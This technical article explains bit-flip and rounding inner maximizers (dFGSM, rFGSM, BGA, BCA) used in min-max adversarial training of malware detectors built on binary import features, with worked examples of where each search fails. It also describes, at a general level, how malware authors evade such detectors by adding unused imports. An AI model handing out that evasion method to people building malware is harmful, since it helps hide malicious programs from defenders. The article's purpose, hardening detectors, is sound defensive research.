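# Bit-flip inner maximizers for adversarial training of binary-feature malware detectors

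## Malware detectors with yes-or-no features, and training them on the worst case

Bit-flip inner maximizers are search procedures for hardening malware detectors against evasion. These detectors take a program as a long list of zeros and ones, one for each property it may have, and return a probability that the program is malicious. An attacker can often evade such a detector by adding a few harmless properties to the malware. One defence is to carry out this attack during training. At every step, a search procedure looks for the modified malware on which the detector does worst, and the detector is then trained on the result. The search is called an "inner" maximization because it is part of a larger problem, minimizing the detector's error.

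The approach combines two lines of work. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) adapted an attack on image classifiers to Android malware by adding one feature at a time; its conference version is *Adversarial examples for malware detection* (2017). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treated training robust image classifiers as a min-max problem. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) applied min-max training to Windows malware and proposed four inner maximizers, two that round a gradient attack to bits and two that flip bits directly.

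### From a program to a probability

Windows programs are stored in the Portable Executable (PE) format. They almost always use functions from shared libraries, for tasks such as opening files or sending data, and each program's file lists these imports in a table. When Windows loads the program, it scans the table to find the libraries and functions, as Lukan (2013) explains in *The Import Directory*. A detector can read the same table without running the program.

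Al-Dujaili and colleagues collected 34,995 malicious and 19,696 benign PE files, which together import 22,761 different functions. They represent each program as a vector $x$ in $\{0,1\}^m$ with $m = 22{,}761$. Each entry is an indicator feature, which is 1 if the program imports a particular function and 0 if it does not. The group's released code, ALFA-group's *robust-adv-malware-detection* (2018), identifies a function by both its library and its name, so functions with the same name in two libraries count as two features. The vector is a crude description because it leaves out how often, in what order and for what purpose a program calls these functions, and two programs with the same imports have the same vector.

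Other properties can be recorded the same way. Grosse and colleagues used 545,333 features of Android apps, including permissions, hardware access and network addresses. The average app in their data had 48 of these features, so nearly every entry of a typical vector is 0.

The detector of 2018 is an ordinary feed-forward neural network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and replaces a negative result by zero. Two output neurons give a score $z_0$ for "benign" and a score $z_1$ for "malicious", and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

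$$p = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_0}+e^{z_1}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the program is malicious, and the detector picks whichever label has the higher probability. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network, with weights $\theta$, gives to the true label $y$ of a program $x$ (1 for malware, 0 for benign). A malware sample with $p = 0.99$ has a loss of 0.01, one with $p = 0.5$ a loss of 0.69, and one with $p = 0.01$ a loss of 4.6. A higher loss on malware means that the program looks more benign to the network, and above 0.69 the detector labels it benign.

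### What an attacker may change

Evasion means changing a malicious program so that the detector labels it benign but the program still does its damage. Grosse and colleagues added at most 20 features to each Android app, with an average of 11 to 15. These changes made networks with two hidden layers of 200 neurons miss between 63 and 78 percent of the malware they had previously caught. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) still describes accurate static detectors as easy to evade with a few modifications.

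A malware attack has to keep the program working, just as an image attack has to keep the picture looking the same to a person. An attacker can add a function to the import table and never call it; Windows looks up one more address when it loads the program, which then runs as before. But if the attacker deletes an import that the code calls, the call can't reach its function and the program may crash. The addition-only rule therefore lets malware gain features (0 to 1) but never lose its original ones (1 to 0).

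The rule assumes that adding features is harmless and removing them is impossible, but neither is always true. Some additions break a program, since Windows will refuse to load a program that imports a function missing from its library. Some removals are possible, because a program can look up a function while running instead of listing it in advance. Grosse and colleagues were more careful about additions, allowing only features that an attacker can add in the app's manifest. This file declares the app's components and permissions, and an extra line in it does not interfere with the code. Al-Dujaili and colleagues let the attacker add any absent imports, in any number.

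Under this rule the vectors that an attacker can reach from malware $x$ form the feasible set

$$S(x) = \{\bar{x} \in \{0,1\}^m : \bar{x}_j = 1 \text{ wherever } x_j = 1\}.$$

Every feature that $x$ lacks can stay absent or appear, which gives two choices for each, so $S(x)$ has 2 to the power of the number of absent features as its size. With three features, malware $[1,0,0]$ has two absent features and four reachable versions:

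$$S([1,0,0]) = \{[1,0,0],\ [1,1,0],\ [1,0,1],\ [1,1,1]\}.$$

The set always includes the original, because the attacker may change nothing. Malware $[0,1,1]$ has only two versions, itself and $[1,1,1]$, which is also a version of $[1,0,0]$. At full scale, the set is too large to enumerate. For a program with 100 imports out of 22,761, the number of feasible vectors has 6,822 digits.

### The min-max objective

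Natural training picks the weights that give the lowest average loss on unmodified programs. Min-max training replaces the loss on each malware sample by the highest loss anywhere in its feasible set. For a batch of $s$ programs, of which the first $r$ are malicious, the objective of Al-Dujaili and colleagues is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{s}\left[\ \sum_{i=1}^{r}\ \max_{\bar{x}\in S(x_i)} L(\theta,\bar{x},1)\ +\ \sum_{i=r+1}^{s} L(\theta,x_i,0)\ \right].$$

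The first sum is the worst-case loss on malware, and the second is the ordinary loss on benign files. Mądry and colleagues maximized the loss for every image, whatever its class. The malware version does so only for malware because the person who modifies a program is normally its author, and someone who writes a benign program has nothing to gain from making it look malicious. Grosse and colleagues had already ignored that case for the same reason. The 2018 work leaves one exception for later, in which someone could plant altered benign files in the training data to degrade the detector.

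The objective is attractive because solving it would provide a guarantee. If the worst-case loss on a malware sample is below 0.69, no combination of added features gets that sample past the detector. But the guarantee depends on the true maximum, and the set of possible versions is too large to search exhaustively. In practice, an inner maximizer returns a vector with a high loss, perhaps not the highest, and training lowers the loss on that vector. Versions that the search never reaches may still evade the detector.

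In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained a large image classifier on single-step attacks. The classifier labelled 73.9 percent of images correctly under a single-step attack that could shift each colour value by up to 16 out of 255. Its accuracy was only 1.5 percent under a multi-step attack with the same limit. A detector's low loss on its own training attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and the choice of inner maximizer matters a good deal.

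### The training loop

Al-Dujaili and colleagues call their training framework SLEIPNIR. Its loop closely follows the one that Kurakin and colleagues wrote for images, and repeats three operations:

1. Draw a batch of malicious and benign programs.
2. Run the inner maximizer on each malware sample, against the network as it stands at that moment, and put the version it returns in the place of the original. Leave the benign programs alone.
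3. Compute the average loss on the altered batch and change the weights by one step of Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent.

In the 2018 experiments, each batch held 16 programs, and training made 150 passes through the data. With 11,400 malware samples in the training set, training a single detector required 1.7 million searches of 50 steps each. After each pass, ALFA-group's code also computes the loss on separate validation data. For malware, it uses the larger of the losses before and after an attack. It keeps the weights from the pass with the lowest total validation loss.

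The second operation distinguishes the loop from simpler schemes. As the weights change, so do the features that fool the network, and an attack computed earlier becomes outdated. Grosse and colleagues had tried a simpler scheme in which they attacked a finished network once, added the resulting samples to its training data and trained for one more pass. With 100 such samples, the share of malware that evaded one of their networks fell from 73 to 67 percent, but with 250 it rose to as much as 79 percent. They suggested repeating the attack against each new network. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* that one-shot adversarial training often fails against attackers who adapt to the detector through reinforcement learning, or trial and error.

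### Gradient steps on zeros and ones

Each search needs some indication of which features to add, usually the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Training works backwards through the network from the output to compute how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. Continuing the same calculation back to the input gives the response to small changes in each input entry. The partial derivative $\partial L/\partial x_j$ is the rate at which the loss rises as entry $j$ increases and everything else stays fixed. If it is large and positive for a function that the malware does not import, adding that function looks promising.

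Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) on this quantity. It moves every input by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up where the derivative is positive and down where it is negative:

$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)).$$

If the loss were exactly linear in the inputs, no other change of at most $\varepsilon$ per input would raise it more. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the attack to work, and that tiny changes across thousands of inputs, each in the direction that raises the loss, add up to a large change in the output. When they trained one type of network on such examples, its error rate under the attack on handwritten digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent.

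One long step can overshoot, since the gradient changes along the way. The multi-step form takes $k$ short steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\right).$$

The operator $\Pi$ moves any entry outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. Mądry and colleagues used this method, a form of projected gradient descent, as their inner maximizer. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and it kept ending at nearly the same loss. This suggests that images with much higher loss, if they exist, are hard to find with gradients. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their hardened networks kept 89 percent accuracy on handwritten digits but only 46 percent on small colour photographs.

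None of this carries over directly to imports. Take the malware $[1,0,0]$ and suppose that the gradient has signs $(+,+,-)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, one step leads to $[1.02,\ 0.02,\ -0.02]$, and clipping to the range from 0 to 1 leaves $[1,\ 0.02,\ 0]$. The second entry is invalid because a program either has an import or lacks it. Pixels are discrete too, but a pixel has 256 levels and an attack can move it by just one. An indicator feature has only two levels, and as Grosse and colleagues point out, the only possible addition raises an entry by exactly 1. The derivative gives only the slope at the starting point, and the loss may rise at first and then fall before the entry reaches 1. Several additions that each look good alone may also work against each other.

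Grosse and colleagues dealt with this by searching only vectors of zeros and ones. Their method, masked greedy addition, computes the derivative of the probability of "benign" with respect to each absent feature that the attacker may add. It sets the feature with the largest derivative to 1, then recomputes the derivatives at the new vector. It stops when the detector labels the malware benign, when it has made 20 additions, or when no remaining derivative is positive. Two of the four maximizers of Al-Dujaili and colleagues likewise visit only vectors of zeros and ones, but follow the gradient of the loss. The other two let the entries take fractional values during the search and round them to bits at the end.

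## Two methods that round a gradient attack to bits

Al-Dujaili and colleagues adapt a technique from linear programming for yes-or-no decisions, such as which warehouses a company should open. The technique lets each decision take any value between 0 and 1, solves this easier, "relaxed" problem, and rounds the answer to zeros and ones. A linear programming solver can find the exact optimum of the relaxed problem, but a neural network's loss is too irregular for that. Al-Dujaili and colleagues instead use the multi-step gradient sign method to climb towards a high loss, then round the point it reaches. Their two methods differ only in the rounding. dFGSM is deterministic and compares every feature with the same threshold, while rFGSM draws a random threshold for each feature.

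### The procedure

Given malware $x$, a number of steps $k$ and a step size $\varepsilon$, both methods do the following:

1. Start at the malware itself, $x^0 = x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, move every entry by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its derivative's sign, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. Do this $k$ times.
3. Round every entry of the final point $x^k$ to 0 or 1.
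4. Set every feature that the original malware had back to 1.
5. Compare the loss of the new vector with the loss of $x$. Return the new vector unless its loss is lower; in that case, return $x$.

Rounding and restoring feature $j$ fit into a single formula. For dFGSM it is

$$\bar{x}_j = \mathbf{1}\{x_j^{k} > \alpha\} \lor x_j, \qquad \alpha = 0.5,$$

and for rFGSM it is

$$\bar{x}_j = \mathbf{1}\{x_j^{k} > \alpha_j\} \lor x_j, \qquad \alpha_j \sim U(0,1).$$

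The expression $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The symbol $\lor$ means OR, so $\bar{x}_j$ is 1 if the rounded value is 1 or the original malware had the feature. $U(0,1)$ is the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. In the 2018 definition, $\alpha$ can be any fixed value from 0 to 1, and ALFA-group's code uses 0.5 by default.

rFGSM sets an absent feature if a uniform random number falls below the feature's final value, so that value is the feature's probability of being present in the result. For example, an absent feature that ends at 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of being set. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, describe the two schemes the same way, except that their deterministic version rounds a value of exactly 0.5 up, whereas the 2018 formula rounds it down.

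The OR in step 4 always puts the result in the feasible set, and the comparison in step 5 ensures that training never receives an easier example than the original malware. But step 5 tests only one candidate, even when the search has computed 50 gradients ($k = 50$). If that candidate is easier than the original, the detector trains on the unmodified malware.

### What 50 steps of 0.02 do to a feature

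The 2018 experiments used $k = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, whose product is 1. An absent feature starts at 0. If its derivative is positive at every step, it reaches 1 and both methods add it. If its derivative is negative at every step, clipping holds it at 0 and neither method adds it.

Suppose a feature's derivative is positive for 15 steps and zero for the rest. The feature ends at 0.30, so dFGSM never adds it, while rFGSM adds it 30 percent of the time. After 35 upward steps it would end at 0.70, so dFGSM would always add it and rFGSM would add it 70 percent of the time. The table gives the outcomes for an absent feature that is never clipped.

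| Upward minus downward steps | Final value | dFGSM adds the feature | rFGSM adds the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | always | always |
| 35 | 0.70 | always | 70% of the time |
| 15 | 0.30 | never | 30% of the time |
| 0 | 0.00 | never | never |

With these settings, the two methods can return different values only for features whose derivative changes sign or vanishes during the 50-step search.

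The two methods can give very different results when many features end between 0 and 1, because fixed rounding turns a weak tendency shared by many features into all or nothing, while random rounding preserves it on average. If 100 absent features end at 0.30, dFGSM adds none of them and rFGSM adds 30 on average. If they end at 0.70, dFGSM adds all 100 and rFGSM adds about 70.

Clipping also makes the order of the steps matter. A feature that rises for 30 steps and then falls for 20 ends at 0.20. If the 20 downward steps come first, clipping keeps the feature at 0, and the 30 upward steps then take it to 0.60. dFGSM adds the feature only in the second case, even though both cases have 30 upward and 20 downward steps. Later gradients therefore count for more than early ones, which is reasonable if the search is moving towards better points but less so if it is drifting away from the original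 malware.

How often features end in between is an empirical question. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, Podschwadt and Takabi (2019) ran both attacks against a detector that used 500 features of Android apps. Both attacks changed 7.16 features on average and evaded the detector equally often, and they concluded that the rounding scheme "matters little". The matching averages suggest that nearly all the derivatives kept their signs. They saw the same pattern on a second detector, built from permission data from 398 apps, which both attacks evaded every time. However, neither detector had any defence, and gradients may be less steady during min-max training, when the network keeps changing in response to the attack.

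### How far the steps must reach

An absent feature rises by at most $\varepsilon$ per step, so it can't end above $k\varepsilon$. For dFGSM to add anything at all, this limit has to exceed the threshold:

$$k\varepsilon > \alpha.$$

If no feature ever crosses the rounding threshold, dFGSM returns the original malware every time, and min-max training becomes natural training that takes much more computation. No error message would reveal this. With a threshold of 0.5 and steps of 0.02, a feature needs at least 26 more upward steps than downward ones to cross the threshold, ignoring clipping.

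The condition is less strict for rFGSM, because a random threshold can be close to 0. If $k\varepsilon = 0.5$, a feature that rises at every step has an even chance of ending up in the result. It is certain to be added only if $k\varepsilon$ is at least 1.

The default values in the released code are right at the limit of the condition. Its dFGSM and rFGSM functions take 25 steps of 0.02 unless the user specifies otherwise. In exact arithmetic, these steps add up to 0.5, which does not pass a threshold of 0.5, so dFGSM would add nothing. In the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks normally use, the 25 steps add up to about 0.50000006, so a feature that rises at every step passes because of rounding error, but one that misses a single step does not. The published experiments avoided the problem because they took 50 steps, which is also the setting in the configuration file that comes with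 the code. The problem affects anyone who calls the dFGSM function directly without setting the number of steps.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues chose 50 steps so that each step would be small enough to follow the gradient as it changes, and the steps together would reach far enough that rounding does not erase the progress. A few large steps would also satisfy the inequality. For example, three steps of 0.4 reach 1.2 before clipping. But they would sample the gradient at only three points, the first of which is the malware itself. Many tiny steps follow the gradient more closely, but each one requires another gradient computation.

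Later work has kept the number of steps times the step size at 1. Li and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, trained an rFGSM detector for Android malware with 100 steps of 0.01. Li, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *PAD*, went back to 50 steps of 0.02, though their attack could also remove some features from an app.

### A search through incomplete malware

The sign step applies to all features, including those the malware already has, which start at 1. If the derivative of an original feature is negative, meaning that the malware would look more benign without it, the feature drops to 0.98 after one step, 0.5 after 25 and 0 after 50. The final OR restores it, but until then the search computes gradients at points where some of the malware's original features are reduced or missing. The features most likely to be reduced are those that identify it as malware.

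This violates the addition-only rule during the search but never in the result. It would do no harm if the loss were linear, because the derivative with respect to each feature would be the same everywhere. In a neural network, the effect of adding one import depends on which others are present, so the search may find what would help a program the attacker can't produce.

A small invented detector shows how badly this can go. It has three features, and the malware is $[1,0,0]$. Let $s = z_0 - z_1$ be the lead of the "benign" score over the "malicious" one, and suppose that

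$$s = -x_1 + (x_1 - 0.75)(x_3 - x_2).$$

The loss on malware is $\ln(1+e^{s})$, which rises with $s$. For the original malware, $s = -1$ and the loss is 0.31. Adding the second feature lowers $s$ to $-1.25$ and the loss to 0.25. Adding the third raises $s$ to $-0.75$ and the loss to 0.39. Adding both brings $s$ back to $-1$. The best feasible answer is therefore $[1,0,1]$.

With 50 steps of 0.02, the search takes a different path. The derivative for the first feature is always negative, so this feature falls steadily from 1 to 0. While it is above 0.75, for the first 13 steps, the third feature rises to 0.26 and the second stays at 0. Once it drops below 0.75, the derivatives for the second and third features swap signs. Over the remaining 37 steps, the second feature rises to 0.74 and the third falls back to 0. The search ends at $[0,\ 0.74,\ 0]$, where the loss is 1.01. A detector would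 label this input benign, but no real program can have a feature value of 0.74.

Rounding at 0.5 and restoring the first feature gives $[1,1,0]$, the worst choice in the feasible set. Its loss of 0.25 is lower than the original's, so dFGSM returns the original, $[1,0,0]$. rFGSM also returns $[1,0,0]$, whether or not the second feature passes its random threshold. If the first feature had stayed at 1 throughout, the derivatives would have kept their signs, the third feature would have reached 1.0, and both methods would have found the right answer.

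Keeping the original features in place takes only a small change to the clipping step. Instead of clipping every entry to the range from 0 to 1, the search can clip entry $j$ to the range from $x_j$ to 1:

$$x_j^{t+1} = \Pi_{[x_j,1]}\left(x_j^{t} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\frac{\partial L(\theta,x^{t},1)}{\partial x_j}\right).$$

An original feature can then only be 1. Li and colleagues describe a general form of this attack, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each feature based on what an attacker can add or remove, and enforces both at every step.

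The 2018 experiments do not compare the two kinds of search, so the size of the effect on real detectors is unclear. Programs have few of the 22,761 possible imports, but the detector reacts to those few. The detour might also help occasionally, because a network may be unresponsive around malware it recognizes with great confidence, and moving away from such a point can expose additions that matter. The final comparison limits the damage when the detour fails, but it accepts or rejects all of a candidate's additions together. A candidate with 40 useful additions and 10 harmful ones keeps all 50 if its loss is higher overall.

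*On Visual Hallmarks of Robustness to Adversarial Malware* (Huang, Al-Dujaili and colleagues, 2018) reports an observation that fits this account. It tracks the loss on a malware sample during an rFGSM search against a detector trained with rFGSM. The loss rose during the search, but the changes reset to 0 at the last step. The paper's explanation is that the loss had not risen enough to overcome the rounding threshold. With random thresholds, this explanation seems incomplete. If 100 absent features had ended at 0.04, the chance that none of them rounded to 1 would have been below 2 percent. Perhaps nearly all absent features ended at 0 and the loss rose because the values of original features fell, in which case the OR would cancel the gain. Or perhaps the rounded candidate had a lower loss than the original malware, and the final comparison discarded it. Either way, a high loss in the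 relaxation is poor evidence that the search has found a feasible version with a high loss.

### No limit on the number of additions

Gradient attacks on images keep each pixel within a small distance of its original value. That limit is meaningless for indicator features because, as Podschwadt and Takabi point out, the largest change to any feature is 1 whether the attacker flips one feature or many. A useful limit would have to cap the number of changed features, and neither dFGSM nor rFGSM has such a cap.

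The sign function makes large numbers of additions likely because it discards the size of the derivative. A feature that would barely affect the loss moves as fast as one that would change it greatly. If 1,000 absent imports have positive derivatives throughout the search, both methods add all 1,000 after 50 steps, even if most of those derivatives are tiny. In the test by Podschwadt and Takabi, the rounding methods changed 7.16 features on average, while masked greedy addition, which stops once the malware evades the detector, changed 1.89.

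The two rounding methods give very different results if the search stops early. With the same 1,000 imports, each import stands at 0.02 after one step, and rFGSM adds 20 of them on average. It adds about 200 after 10 steps and 500 after 25. In theory, dFGSM adds none up to step 25 and all 1,000 from step 26 onwards. The number of steps therefore roughly controls how many imports rFGSM adds, but it only determines whether dFGSM adds all of them or none. Li and colleagues saw this pattern when they attacked Android detectors. Their rFGSM attack produced small changes at the first step, while a related gradient attack that rounds at 0.5 did so only around step 20.

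The min-max objective allows unlimited additions because its feasible set doesn't limit their number. But the search returns only one vector, which may be far from the original malware, and an attacker with a small perturbation budget will use versions much closer to it. Training the detector to recognize a program with 1,000 extra imports doesn't necessarily train it to recognize the same program with 10, especially if the 10 are well chosen. A search can avoid unnecessary additions by rounding more selectively. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's newer scheme does this by adding features one at a time until the detector classifies the malware as benign.

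### New thresholds at every pass

Min-max training attacks each malware sample anew at every pass through the data. Late in training, the weights barely change between passes, so dFGSM follows nearly the same path each time and tends to return the same vector. When it does, the detector keeps training on the same modified program.

rFGSM draws new rounding thresholds for every search, so even if two searches follow identical paths, a feature that ends between 0 and 1 can round to 0 in one and 1 in the other. For a feature at 0.30, there is a 9 percent chance that two independent draws both add it and a 49 percent chance that neither does, so they agree with a probability of 58 percent. For 20 such features, the chance that two draws agree on all of them is about 1 in 54,000. The detector then trains on a different combination of additions at nearly every pass, which requires one random number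 per feature.

The randomness behind this variety also lowers the quality of individual examples. A random draw does not account for how features work together, so it may include an import that is useful only alongside another that it leaves out. The code draws one set of thresholds per search. It could draw ten and keep the result with the highest loss, which would take little time compared with the 50 gradient steps.

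The released code contains a second source of randomness, which is off by default. It can start the search at a random feasible vector instead of the original malware, much as Mądry and colleagues restarted their image attack from random points. But this option adds each absent feature with a probability of one half, so a program with 100 imports would start with about 11,400. In the published experiments, every search started at the original malware, and only the random thresholds varied the results. The thresholds affect only features that end between 0 and 1. If the derivatives all keep their signs, no features do, and rFGSM returns the same result every time, as dFGSM does.

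## Two methods that flip bits directly

dFGSM and rFGSM search among fractional values that no program can have, and they test only one rounded vector at the end. Bit gradient ascent (BGA) and bit coordinate ascent (BCA) work with zeros and ones throughout. Each step leads from one feasible version of the malware to another, so the search can compute the loss of every version it visits and return the one with the highest loss. Al-Dujaili and colleagues proposed both methods for this reason. BGA can flip thousands of features in one step, while BCA flips only one.

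### The gain from flipping a feature

A search over bits could compute the loss after every possible flip, but with 22,761 features that would take up to 22,761 trials per step. Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues (2020), in *The Robust Malware Detection Challenge and Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search*, rejected this as too slow, since it sometimes takes hundreds of flips to reach a point that no single flip improves. Using the gradient is faster because one backward pass through the network estimates the effect of every flip at once.

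Adding an absent feature raises its entry by 1, so the loss should change by about $\partial L/\partial x_j$. Removing a feature lowers its entry by 1, so the loss should change by about the same amount with the opposite sign. One formula covers both cases:

$$g_j = (1-2x_j^{t})\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j^{t}}.$$

Here $x^t$ is the vector after $t$ steps. The factor $(1-2x_j^t)$ is 1 for an absent feature and $-1$ for a present one, so $g_j$ estimates how much the loss would rise if the search flipped feature $j$. The estimate would be exact if the loss were linear.

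The factor also lets a search reverse its earlier flips. An import that raised the loss when the search added it may lower the loss once other imports are present. Its derivative is then negative, so its gain from a flip is positive and the search can remove it.

### How the two methods take a step

Both methods start at the malware itself, $x^0 = x$, and repeat the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current vector, and from it the gain $g_j$ of every feature.
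2. Select the features to flip. BGA selects every feature whose gain reaches a threshold, and BCA selects the feature with the largest gain.
3. Flip the selected features from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.
4. Set every feature that the original malware had back to 1.
5. Compute the loss of the new vector, and keep a copy of the vector if this loss is the highest so far.

After $k$ steps, the search returns the best vector it has visited, which may be the original. In symbols, a step of BGA is

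$$x_j^{t+1} = \left(x_j^{t} \oplus \mathbf{1}\left\{g_j \ge \frac{\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_2}{\sqrt{m}}\right\}\right) \lor x_j,$$

and a step of BCA is

$$x_j^{t+1} = \left(x_j^{t} \oplus \mathbf{1}\{j = j^*\}\right) \lor x_j, \qquad j^* \in \arg\max_{i}\, g_i.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means XOR, which flips a bit only if the condition in braces holds. The OR with $x_j$ enforces the addition-only rule, as in the rounding methods.

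Keeping the best vector found so far makes a bad step fairly harmless. BCA always flips the feature with the largest gain, even when every gain is negative, so it can move past a peak in the loss to vectors with lower loss, but it still returns the vector at the peak.

ALFA-group's code uses the first of its $k$ rounds to evaluate the starting vector, so setting $k = 50$ allows 49 rounds of flips. BCA can therefore add at most 49 imports to a program, but BGA can add more.

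### BGA's threshold

The threshold $\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_2/\sqrt{m}$ is the root-mean-square of the $m$ derivatives, a measure of their typical size. If all the derivatives had the same size, each would equal the threshold. Al-Dujaili and colleagues reason that a feature whose gain reaches the threshold contributes at least an equal share to the gradient's length.

Unlike the sign method, BGA ignores features with tiny derivatives, but it can still add many features. Suppose a program has 100 of the 22,761 imports and the derivatives for the others follow a bell curve centered on zero. About 16 percent of the absent imports would pass BGA's threshold, so it would add about 3,600 imports in its first step.

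Additions made in the same step may work against each other. For example, in a large detector where only two absent imports matter, adding the first alone might raise the lead of the "benign" score by 1 and adding the second alone might raise it by 0.9, while adding both lowers it by 1.1. Both individual gains pass the threshold, so BGA adds both imports and makes the program look more malicious. At the new vector, removing either import appears to help, so BGA removes both and returns to the starting vector. It alternates between these two vectors until the steps run out, then returns the original malware. BCA adds only the first import and finds the best answer after one step. Verwer and colleagues also note that a search can cycle by flipping bits back and forth.

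### Masked greedy addition in the same code

Grosse and colleagues' masked greedy addition also changes one feature at a time. Al-Dujaili and colleagues used it for comparison, and ALFA-group's code describes its version as bit coordinate ascent with the gradient of the output. Write $p_1$ for the probability of "malicious" and $p_0 = 1 - p_1$ for the probability of "benign". At each step, the code flips the feature with the largest value of

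$$(1-x_j^{t})\,\frac{\partial \ln p_0}{\partial x_j^{t}}.$$

The mask $(1-x_j^t)$ is 1 for an absent feature and 0 for a present one. Multiplying by it gives every present feature a score of 0, so a present feature can't outrank an absent feature with a positive derivative.

The code adapts the 2016 method to the training loop. The original's list of safe additions and its stopping rules suit an attacker who needs one working program with few changes. Training needs a vector for every malware sample, preferably the one with the highest loss, so the code allows any absent import, uses all its steps and returns the best vector it has visited, as BCA does.

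When no absent import has a positive derivative, the largest value is 0, which all the present features share. The code flips every feature with the largest value, so it removes all the present features, and the OR then restores the original ones. The search restarts from the original malware. This wastes steps but doesn't lose the best vector, which the code has already saved.

### Why the choice of objective makes no difference

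As defined, masked greedy addition differs from BCA in two respects. It tries to increase the probability of "benign" instead of the loss, and it masks the features that are present. Al-Dujaili and colleagues emphasize the first difference, arguing that the method raises the output of the "benign" neuron without taking the "malicious" one into account, so it does not necessarily end at a version that has a low probability of "malicious". They use this to explain why training with it leads to different errors from training with their own methods.

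This explanation does not fit a detector with two outputs and a softmax. Let $v = z_1 - z_0$ be the lead of the "malicious" score over the "benign" one, the reverse of the difference $s$ used earlier. Both probabilities depend on $v$ alone:

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}, \qquad p_0 = \frac{1}{1+e^{v}}.$$

The loss on malware is $L = -\ln p_1 = \ln(1+e^{-v})$, and the code's "benign" output is $\ln p_0 = -\ln(1+e^{v})$. Differentiating both gives

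$$\nabla L = -p_0\,\nabla v, \qquad \nabla \ln p_0 = -p_1\,\nabla v,$$

and therefore

$$p_0\,\nabla \ln p_0 = p_1\,\nabla L.$$

The two gradients are positive multiples of each other. If $p_1 = 0.9$, every entry of the "benign" gradient is nine times the corresponding entry of the loss gradient. The entries have the same signs and order, so both objectives rank the absent features identically. The plain probability that Grosse and colleagues used in 2016 also gives this ranking, because $\nabla p_0 = p_1\,\nabla L$. Switching objectives would not affect BGA either, since its threshold scales in proportion to the gradient.

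Al-Dujaili and colleagues' account would be right for the raw score $z_0$, before the softmax. Adding an import could raise $z_0$ by 2 and $z_1$ by 3. A search that follows $z_0$ would favor this change, even though it makes the program look more malicious overall. This can't happen with the softmax probabilities, because they add up to one, so one can rise only if the other falls. The paper describes a log-softmax on the network's two outputs, and the released code applies one.

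Rounding error can break the identity when the detector is extremely confident. If $p_0$ is below about 6 in 100 million, 32-bit arithmetic rounds $p_1$ to exactly 1, and the computed loss gradient omits the part that comes from the "malicious" score. The two objectives may then rank features differently until a few additions reduce the detector's confidence. Otherwise, the main difference between the two functions in the code is the mask.

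### How BCA stalls

BCA compares the gains of all features, including those present in the original malware. Suppose the detector relies heavily on an import that the malware already has. Removing it may raise the estimated loss more than any addition would. If so, BCA selects this import, XOR removes it, and OR restores it. The vector has not changed, so every remaining step computes the same gradient, then selects and restores the same import.

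The search stalls at $x^t$ whenever the largest gain belongs to an original feature:

$$\max_{i:\,x_i=1} g_i \;>\; \max_{j:\,x_j=0} g_j.$$

For the detector, this means one import in the original program is stronger evidence of malware than any available change is of a benign program. Useful additions may still exist, perhaps enough to evade the detector, but BCA never makes them.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues do not report this behaviour. It is an inference from their definition, whose argmax runs over all $m$ features, and from the released code, where masked greedy addition masks features that are already present but BCA does not.

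How often BCA stalls depends on the detector and the program. A program with 100 imports lacks 22,661 others, so at the start one of those may well have a larger gain than any original import. But BCA adds the imports with the largest gains first. If the detector is roughly linear, the best remaining addition has a smaller gain at each step while the gains of the original imports stay the same, so a stall becomes more likely. If BCA stalls at the first step, it returns the original malware, and the detector trains on an unmodified sample.

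### An example with four features

Consider an invented detector with four features, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and the score

$$v = -0.9 + 3a - 2b - c + 0.5d.$$

The detector labels a program malicious if $v$ is above 0. The malware has only the first feature, so it starts at $(1,0,0,0)$ with $v = 2.1$. The detector gives it an 89 percent probability of being malicious. The best feasible attack adds $b$ and $c$, which lowers $v$ to $-0.9$.

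Because $\nabla L = -p_0\nabla v$, all gains share the factor $p_0$, which does not affect any choice below. Without it, the initial gains are 3 for removing $a$, 2 for adding $b$, 1 for adding $c$ and $-0.5$ for adding $d$.

BCA selects $a$, removes it and restores it. BCA stays at $v = 2.1$ for the rest of the search and returns the original malware.

For BGA, the length of the gradient is $\sqrt{9+4+1+0.25} = 3.77$. Dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives a threshold of 1.89. Features $a$ and $b$ pass and $c$ does not. BGA flips both, and the OR restores $a$, giving $(1,1,0,0)$ with $v = 0.1$. At this vector only $a$ passes, so at every later step BGA removes $a$ and the OR restores it. The detector therefore still detects the malware, but by a small margin.

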